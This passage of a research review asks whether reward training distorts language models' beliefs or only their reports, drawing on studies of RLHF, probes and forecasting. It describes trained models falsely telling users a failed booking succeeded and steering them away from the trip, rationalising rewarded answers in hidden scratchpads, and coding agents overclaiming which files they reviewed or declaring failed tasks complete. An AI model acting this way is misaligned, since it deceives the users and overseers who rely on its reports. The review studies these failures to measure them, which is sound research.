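The table also shows that the model had not lost the distinction altogether. Given that the three conditions were equally common, a "yes" was correct 73% of the time before RLHF and only 39% afterwards. The trained model rarely said that a feature was missing, but it was right 79% of the time when it did, compared with 75% before RLHF.

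Liang and colleagues estimated the model's belief by asking it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of its answer. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. After RLHF, the model asserted features far more often, even when its estimated belief was low. They conclude that the model stopped being committed to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it. Their evidence is a plot of how often the model makes a claim at each level of belief rather than a single figure for the change in belief, so the size of that change is less certain than the fall in V.

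They also defined a Bullshit Index, which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the model's belief and its yes-or-no claim. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, which they interpret as growing indifference to truth. But it also rises when a model lowers its bar for saying "yes." Suppose the coding agent's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it writes "works" whenever its estimate is above 0.5, the correlation is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If it writes "works" whenever its estimate is above 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.38 and the index rises to 0.62, although the estimate still fully determines the claim. Whether the model has become indifferent or has only lowered its bar, its report has changed and its belief has not. But a lowered bar is easier to repair, because the developer only has to raise it again.

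A yes-or-no comparison also misses statements that are true but misleading, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns that omits its risks. In Marketplace, RLHF made such statements more common and raised the estimated harm that each did to the user's purchase from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of user benefit.

### Whether multiple-choice answers measure belief

A multiple-choice answer is also an output of the trained network. RLHF rewarded the Marketplace assistants for pleasing customers in conversation, not for choosing an option in a test. Their test answers may have stayed accurate because the training had little effect on answers in that format. The experiment would then be comparing a heavily trained report with a lightly trained one. The accurate answers still show that the models retained the information and that it could control some of their behavior.

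A direct check is to compare a model's multiple-choice answers with probes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for six base models and their post-trained versions. In one test, the task was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. The table gives the AUROC for three of the models.

| Model | Probe, base model | Probe, final model | Answers, base model | Answers, after imitation training | Answers, final model |
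|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not released | 1.00 |

The probe shows that the truth was already available in the Apertus base model before post-training. The model's answers alone would suggest that it believed roughly the opposite of the truth and that post-training corrected this belief. Both base models with poor answers said "False" to almost every statement.

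Post-training had the opposite effect when the models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds well, but post-training made the answers less accurate on average. On summaries of textbook chapters, for example, the AUROC of Gemma 3 12B's answers fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Some models gave human texts a higher probability of being AI-written than the AI texts. Where Laubrock could follow the stages of training, most of the change came from imitation training, so reinforcement learning is not the main explanation.

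The probabilities were also unreliable as degrees of belief. When a prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" should rise by 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. The order of the options also affected the answers. The OLMo 2 base model called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other.

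A small amount of training can change a model's multiple-choice answers. Laubrock added about 2,000 news articles, correctly labeled as human or AI writing, to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2. The model's answers became almost perfect on new articles but worse than chance on chat messages, where different features distinguish human from AI writing. Probes that read the text itself changed little. A multiple-choice answer therefore reflects both what the model represents and how it has learned to answer that kind of question. In Marketplace, RLHF plausibly changed reports more than beliefs, but a probe for the product feature would test this better.

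### What post-training leaves in place

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they compared the base version, a version trained only to imitate example answers, and the developer's final instruction-tuned version.

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France," and replaced one of its internal activations with the matching activation from "The city of Paris is in France." If the model's answer moved toward "TRUE," that word position and layer carried the fact. The resulting maps for the Llama base model and its post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Activations from a base model nearly always worked when inserted into a post-trained one, but activations from a post-trained model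 often failed in a base one. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

They computed a truth direction as the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements. In Llama, the directions from the three versions were very similar. When tested on the instruction-tuned model, a probe trained on the base model and one trained on the instruction-tuned model itself differed in accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding the base model's truth direction to the instruction-tuned model's activations also shifted its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as adding the instruction-tuned model's own direction.

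The same methods did detect a change in the refusal direction. Removing the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only reduced them to 95%. The stability of the truth direction is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the methods.

Post-training changed the models' confidence, but the cause remains unknown. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain by scaling the scores of all tokens together, without changing which token ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

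These results suggest that a model's core factual beliefs stay stable, but they cover only simple facts about cities, translations and inventors, and the tests never rewarded a false answer. Instruction tuning also combines several methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A coding agent's judgment of its own patch is a harder case, because the agent forms that judgment during the task and has often earned reward for one verdict. A model could keep an internal direction that generally separates true statements from false ones and still represent its own failed patch as working.

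### Reasoning that justifies the rewarded answer

An agent's written reasoning is partly a report and partly a belief. Reward can shape it like any other text the policy produces, but the model also reads it as context for what it writes next. If the coding agent writes "that failure was only a flaky test" in its notes, it may later assign a higher probability to the patch working, even though its weights have not changed since the test failed.

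Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage the user from taking the trip.

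The researchers then gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad for reasoning. They found some signs of deliberate manipulation, but the most striking pattern was strained justification of whatever the training had rewarded, which they call "RL-induced motivated reasoning." Training had not used a scratchpad, so the reasoning was never rewarded directly. The distortion must have spread from the rewarded answers, much as the theory of shared weights predicts. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained models that reasoned before answering. As training went on, the models increasingly misinterpreted or played down instructions that conflicted with the rewarded choice.

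Motivated reasoning makes it harder to tell a false report from a false belief. If the booking assistant acknowledges the error in its scratchpad but denies it in its message, only the report is false. But if it explains the error away in the scratchpad, it may go on to plan as if the ticket existed. Researchers could test whether the mistake is confined to the scratchpad text by deleting that text and asking the model again what the tool returned.

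Another of these experiments suggests that the underlying knowledge can survive. Simulated users described harmful desires, such as a wish to use drugs, and a small minority rewarded the model for encouraging those desires. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice, so it had not lost the ability to give good advice.

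### The objection that training changes only actions

One could object that fine-tuning doesn't change beliefs at all, because a model learns about the world in pretraining and later training only teaches it what to do with that knowledge. Laubrock discusses the related superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mainly teaches a model the format and style of its answers. The stable truth directions and the Marketplace result both fit the view that fine-tuning leaves beliefs unchanged.

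Laubrock's experiments also include evidence against the strict view that training changes only how a model uses its representations. Laubrock copied activations for the words of a negated statement from the imitation-trained OLMo 2 into the base model at layer 12. This change alone closed 82% of the performance gap between the two models. The effect was nearly as large (75%) when the statement came before the question, so the trained model had encoded the statement differently before it processed the question. Training had therefore changed the representation as well as its use. But in Apertus, the same transfer accounted for at most 23% of the improvement, and for none of it when the statement came first.

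This change came from imitation and improved the answers, so it shows that post-training can change how a model represents a statement, but not that reward distorts that representation. The evidence that outcome training itself harms predictions comes from Lu and colleagues' next-state experiments, in which GRPO made a model worse at picking the real outcome of an action. That loss is hard to explain as a change in reporting, because training had not rewarded the model for naming one outcome over another.

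The objection is therefore most convincing for general facts, which the rewarded behavior rarely involves. It is weaker for an agent's judgment of its own work, where the rewarded report and the private estimate are based on the same evidence. None of these studies measured that judgment inside a working agent before and after training.

### Whether a model's states count as beliefs

The question also assumes that models have beliefs. Liang and colleagues cite an essay in which Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu insist that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues reply that one can still speak of a system's effective belief, meaning how it internally represents reality, and compare that with what it claims.

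A difficulty for this reply is that a false belief is mistaken, but a base model's prediction can be false without being mistaken, as long as it fits the text. Suppose a document records the work of a programmer who declares every patch a success. After a broken patch, the best prediction of the next line is "the patch works." That sentence is false, but a base model that predicts it has made no error. On this view, the model's probability for "works" is not a belief about the patch, so there is no belief for later training to corrupt. A reward for correct answers might even be the first part of training to make truth the standard for what the model writes.

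One can answer that the belief is in the model's internal state rather than its output. To predict many kinds of documents, including test logs, the model needs some internal estimate of whether code works. If that estimate responds to evidence and guides many different predictions and actions, it functions as a belief, whatever standard applies to the output.

A successful probe is not enough to show whether the model's belief or only its report has changed. Jayabahu claims only that the secret bit is recoverable, not that the model believes it. The prompt states the bit, so the probe might be picking up a retained copy of the input. When Jayabahu added the probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. By contrast, adding a truth direction had a large effect on answers in the models Du and colleagues tested.

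Yet the Gemma model must use the bit in some form, since it couldn't reliably report the opposite otherwise. Consistent lying is therefore better evidence of a working belief than constant optimism. An agent can write "works" after every patch without estimating whether the patch works, so its reports are compatible with an accurate belief, a distorted belief or no belief at all.

For some predictions, the dispute over whether to call them beliefs makes no practical difference. When the coding agent runs its tests, the next text is the terminal's actual output, so predicting that text well means being right about the code. If the agent gives "passed" a probability of 0.83 in cases where 40% of patches pass, its forecast is wrong.

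## Comparisons of released models: forecasts before and after post-training

A coding agent that expects too many of its patches to pass may make this error only about patches, or the error might spread to questions it was never rewarded on, such as whether a student will pass an exam, since the same weights produce all its predictions. Researchers can look for this spread without training models themselves, because developers have released many models in versions from before and after post-training.

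### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health habits and similar matters. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model states the chance, from 0 to 100, that the student passes. In a separate query, it states the chance that the student does not. If s⁺ is the answer for the good outcome and s⁻ the answer for the bad one, then

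skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

Consistent answers add up to 100 and give a skew of zero. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

In the paper's introductory example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The formula gives a skew of 70 − 85 = −15, so the forecast counts as pessimistic even though it looks hopeful. For a skew of +15, the model would have to assign 70% to success and 45% to failure. The last column below averages the two estimates of success, s⁺ and 100 − s⁻.

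| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Average estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | −15 | 77.5 |
| 70 | 45 | +15 | 62.5 |
| 45 | 70 | +15 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Skew equals s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change it. Skew therefore measures whether a model overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question names. It can't detect a shift toward good news if the two answers still sum to 100%. For example, a model that moved from 60% success and 40% failure to 90% and 10% would score zero both times.

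Of the 16 models tested, 14 had a positive skew, between +4.2 and +16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly, so the inconsistency appears only when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

For six models, a smaller pilot run gives the two averages separately.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Average estimate of success |
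|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku and Gemini Pro all count as optimistic, yet on average they rated failure as more likely than success. In the last column the models differ by only about five points, and Gemini Pro is slightly more pessimistic than Sonnet. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to joint inflation rather than directional optimism, but the same problem affects how the other scores can be read.

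### Opposite shifts in different families

To see what post-training does to skew, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with the chat versions that developers had made from them.

| Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
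| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew toward optimism fell after post-training in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, so the direction seems to depend on how each developer trains its models. The two smallest Qwen models ended up far below zero, so the Qwen models did not simply become more neutral.

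Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that differences in post-training may explain why the skew fell in Qwen and rose most in Gemma 2. Qwen's developers combined DPO with GRPO, using a reward that gave weight to truthfulness. Llama 3's developers used DPO with more weight on helpfulness, and Gemma 2 learned from the output of a larger model.

Models in the same family also share much of their training recipe, so the eleven pairs in the table are closer to a comparison of four recipes than to eleven independent experiments.

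Some of the base scores are unreliable. The two larger Llama base models answered in the required format only 58–63% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%. Formatting failures were equally common for both kinds of outcome, but the unreadable answers may still have had a different skew from the readable ones. For example, the readable answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a skew of −3.1. If they made up 60% of its answers and the other 40% would have averaged +20, the true base skew would be about +6, and the rise after post-training would be 6 points instead of 15.

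The smaller Llama base models usually produced readable answers, but those answers may not have been estimates. A model that answered "33" to every question would have a skew of −34, almost exactly the score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama base model. Part of the 41-point rise may therefore come from the model learning to answer the question at all.

The scenarios also have no true answers, because the student and the exam are made up. Qwen3-14B's two estimates added up to 116 before post-training and to 100 afterwards, so the model became more consistent, but we can't tell whether it became more accurate.

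### Separating imitation from reinforcement

The differences between a chat model and its base model result from everything the developer did in between. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran the training stages themselves and tested the models after each one. They first trained four base models, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters (small and old by current standards), to imitate the preferred replies in about 100,000 comparisons of assistant responses. They then trained one copy of each resulting model with PPO and another with DPO.

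The next test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and both algorithms, and most of the decline came from the imitation stage, which trained the models to copy example replies. A researcher who tested only the first and last versions might have blamed preference training instead. The text the models generated also became more predictable during training, and in two of the four models most of that change happened during imitation.

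The decline does not appear in newer models. The developers of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which are openly documented model lines, published a version after each stage of training. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports the accuracy of these versions on the same benchmark.

| Model line | Base | After imitation | After DPO | After RLVR |
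|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 38% | 45% | 47% | 45% |
| Tülu 3 | 41% | 50% | 49% | 48% |

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that imitation again made the largest difference, but this time it raised accuracy. Some of the increase may come from the prompt format, which was plain for the base models and chat-style for the others. The final stage, which used verifiable rewards, changed accuracy by only one or two points.

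A model's confidence can change even when its accuracy stays steady. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found 258 confident hallucinations in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after imitation, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. The final rate was nearly 14 times the base model's, and about 70% of the total increase came before RLVR. In contrast, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that RLVR made OLMo 3 more reliable, raising the share of its factual claims that had support.

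Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns against attributing differences between public checkpoints to a single training objective. Each training stage starts from the model produced by the previous stage and usually changes the data as well as the objective.

The same work also examined a cleaner case, a series of checkpoints from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that learned to code through GRPO without an imitation stage. Over 2,400 steps, the model's output became less accurate at recalling obligations from its context, falling from 59% to 51% in the harder condition tested. A probe of its activations showed no detectable trend, though this does not prove that the internal information stayed intact. The reward was for code, so the decline looks like the decay of an unrewarded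 skill. The test measured recall of a prompt, which may not change in the same way as forecasting.

### Rewarding forecasts for being right

Other experiments train models to forecast real events and reward them according to what happened. These models get the most reward by giving the true answer or, when the outcome is uncertain, the true probability.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned, and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. The main runs used 10,000 real questions and 100,000 generated by a program from past events. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because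 repeated passes would have taught it the outcomes. All 1,265 test questions came from after the last training question had resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

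ReMax is another algorithm that leaves out the division. Both trained versions became more accurate and better calibrated, although the market's forecasts were still clearly better. An unreadable answer counted as a forecast of 50%, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. With ordinary GRPO, 39% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without the division. This is the overconfidence about chance events that Bereket and Leskovec explained.

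A model might also improve just from seeing more questions and news. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) controlled for this by training one model to prefer whichever of its own forecasts had come closer to the outcome, and another on the same material with random labels. Any advantage of the first model over the second must come from the outcomes.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. They compared five proper scoring rules. Training with the Brier score as the reward lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to an average of 0.166 over three runs, and lowered its ECE from 0.110 to 0.066. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204, so training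 roughly doubled the model's advantage over that baseline.

Much of the gain came from removing a systematic bias. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often, which suggests that the original model had overestimated the probability of the events it was asked about. GPT-OSS-120B was also tested in OptimismBench, where its two answers added up to 106 on average. Both results are consistent with a tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever outcome a question names.

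The correction may partly come from the model learning to expect "no", since only 27% of the training events happened. A model that had learned only this would also score better on the test. AUROC, which a general downward shift in forecasts would not change, rose only from 0.725 to 0.740.

In science, by contrast, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that untrained models underestimated the chance that a hypothesis would find support. Training with proper scoring rules moved their average estimate close to the true rate of one half. In an unfamiliar field, the trained model's estimates stayed in a sensible range, but it lacked the knowledge to rank the hypotheses.

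### What happens to consistency and to guessing

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The questions had no fixed options (for example, who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date), and the model had to give an answer and a confidence. The researchers tried three rewards. Rewarding correctness alone left the model so badly calibrated that its average combined score for answer and confidence was below zero. It would have scored exactly zero by always stating 0% confidence.

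Under the second reward, the one used in RLCR, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. A correct answer at low confidence earned very little, so there was little incentive to guess. Adding another point for each correct answer cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and improved accuracy without hurting the calibration score. The final model was also better calibrated on non-forecasting tests of factual knowledge and science.

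But the model's probabilities for an event and its negation became less consistent. Chandak and colleagues checked whether the two added up to 1, and the average violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063, while violations across ten kinds of consistency check fell by 15% overall. OptimismBench also relies on the relation between an event and its negation. A model can therefore forecast better while doing worse on this kind of test, which is another reason not to read a change in skew as a change in accuracy.

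In the experiments so far, the model read evidence that someone else had collected. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 Polymarket questions to train an agent that ran its own searches. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. On 265 test questions, the agent's Brier score was 0.254, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. If this is the usual squared error, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the questions were hard for both. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that reporting honest probabilities remains the best strategy under a strictly proper score when an agent updates its forecast over several dates.

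The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that when models are tested on past events, the resolved questions may already be in their pretraining data. A model could then get the reward by remembering the answer. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward once they resolve.

### The missing comparison

The forecasting experiments show that outcome reinforcement can improve a model's stated probabilities when the reward depends on their accuracy. But none of the experiments rewarded false forecasts more than true ones, whereas a coding agent's reward may depend on a reviewer believing that its patch works. The starting models had also been through post-training, so the "before" results came from models that had already had some reinforcement learning.

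The questions in the comparisons of released models had little to do with what the training rewarded. For example, no developer rewards a chat model for predicting that a fictional student will pass. Training could leave such forecasts unchanged and still make a model misjudge its own patches, just as RLHF can make a model worse at predicting other people's text without changing its exam score.

The evidence lacks a test of the same model just before and just after outcome-based reinforcement learning, on facts that determined its reward. Researchers could give both versions of the coding agent identical prompts and ask them to estimate how likely particular patches are to pass hidden tests, using some patches written by the agent and some by other programmers. Since the test results are known, researchers could measure accuracy, calibration and the direction of the errors. A second training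 run that rewarded finding bugs would show whether the estimates change with the reward. Adding forecasts of unrelated events with known outcomes would show how far any change extends beyond coding.

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments come closest to this test, but they used small models and artificial tasks, and recorded verdicts rather than probabilities. The first part of the test would not require training a model, because the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 releases include versions from before and after the RLVR stage.

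## Observation of working agents: how they judge and report their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three already trained models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. For every attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files and search the project's history, but it could not edit or run code.

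### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Before the attempt, the estimator saw only the task description and the code. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In another version, it saw the same patch and was told to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
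| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate, 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate, finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, finished patch, told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models overestimated the chance that their finished patches worked by 34 to 55 percentage points, and their estimates barely separated working patches from broken ones. Seeing the patch didn't improve this separation. AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the task, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In a task involving a browser's dark mode, the estimator first gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of an internal setting was hard to know without a reference.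 It gave 82% after seeing plausible code, but the patch failed.

During the attempts, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's cases and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's average confidence dropped to 17%, below its true success rate, but was 61% for the finished patches from the same attempts. A stable belief about the work would not shift like this. The prompt probably affected the estimates a good deal, since the one used during attempts asked about signs of confusion. Three-quarters of the way through, GPT's ECE was 0.19, far better than the 0.42 for finished patches, but its AUROC was 0.53, which means the improvement came mostly from lower confidence overall.

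Telling the estimator to find bugs lowered its estimates and improved calibration. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on working and broken patches (0.11 and 0.12), so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates against known outcomes reduced its ECE to 0.01. The other two models lost more confidence on broken patches than on working ones (0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini, 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude). This suggests that they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even with the instruction, the average estimates work out at roughly 61%, 62% and 47%, still well above the true rates.

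Asking several models offers little protection against wrong predictions. Before the task, all three models predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, and 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

The estimator reviewed the patch in a fresh context, as someone else's work, and had made no earlier claim about it, so the overestimate can't come only from a habit of ending one's own work with good news. Favoritism toward a model's own patches doesn't explain it either. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about all of them. GPT's patches did work more often, so some of the preference for them may be sound judgment. Still, the estimate is itself model output, which post-training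 has shaped.

### Reports checked against the agent's record

An agent can be honestly wrong about whether its patch works, but it has less excuse for being wrong about which files it opened, because its own context contains the record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a benchmark called OverclaimBench on this difference. Its five scenarios ask an agent to review the files in a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs, a billing service, an infrastructure configuration, and a payments service that is about to ship. The files fit in every model's context window. The prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped its review and does not pressure it to lie.

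A program checks the transcript for files the agent touched. It counts a file as touched if any tool's output included at least one line found in no other file in the set. A search that returns one such line is enough, so the program can count a file the agent barely read. A language model then reads the final report alongside the list of touched files and assigns a label. If the agent missed at least one file, the report is an admission if it discloses the gap, an omission if it doesn't mention the gap, and an explicit overclaim if it falsely claims a full reading. Smyth and colleagues classify both omissions and explicit overclaims as misleading.

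Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. Eight of the models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and the other four, which have downloadable weights, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading.

| Model | Touched every file | Admission, if incomplete | Omission, if incomplete | Overclaim, if incomplete |
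|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
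| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The models differ more in how they mislead than in whether they do. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete, while Opus 5 always reported its coverage but got it wrong in most incomplete runs. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. Gemini's figures come from only 40 runs because it refused the three code scenarios.

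These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

### What a false claim hides

An agent could skip some files and still find everything important. To test whether agents did, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to identify each one. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported every defect, and that it stopped reporting a defect once they removed it.

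| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, omission | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, explicit overclaim | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, admission | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim doesn't cause the misses. Detection depended on whether agents read the evidence. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. But users know to look again only if the agent admits the gap.

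Some overclaims may start as honest mistakes about other agents' work. Many coding tools let an agent hand part of a job to subagents, which report back to it. If a subagent falsely reports that it read a folder, the main agent can repeat the claim without knowing it is false. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade delegation for six models. Requiring delegation raised the share of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Delegation increased this share for the Claude models.

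Subagents can't explain most of the problem, though. Opus 5 appears not to use them unless a user asks, and it still overclaimed in 36 of its 100 ordinary runs.

### Claiming success on a failed task

A different kind of study compares an agent's final claim with the state of the environment, without examining the agent's steps. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a claim of completion on a failed task a false success. Some of the data came from AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, where an agent can record its own result as "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they recorded a result.

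That figure has two limitations. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. Among the other two, false success was most common on the easiest tasks (88.2%, against 70.1% on the hardest). On easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success stopped after 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that reported their failure.

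Advani's other source covers newer models and consists of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ²-Bench. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. By model, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Most conversations succeeded, however, with 8,146 real successes and 616 false ones. If every successful agent also said that it had succeeded, about 93% of claims of success were true, even though agents reported a large share of their failures as successes.

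False successes made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks. In those tasks the simulated customer could check the state of the device, while in the other two domains only the agent had access to the database. An agent may be less likely to make a claim that the listener can test, or the customer's replies may correct the agent. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since the telecom tasks also differ in other ways and contain only 15 false successes.

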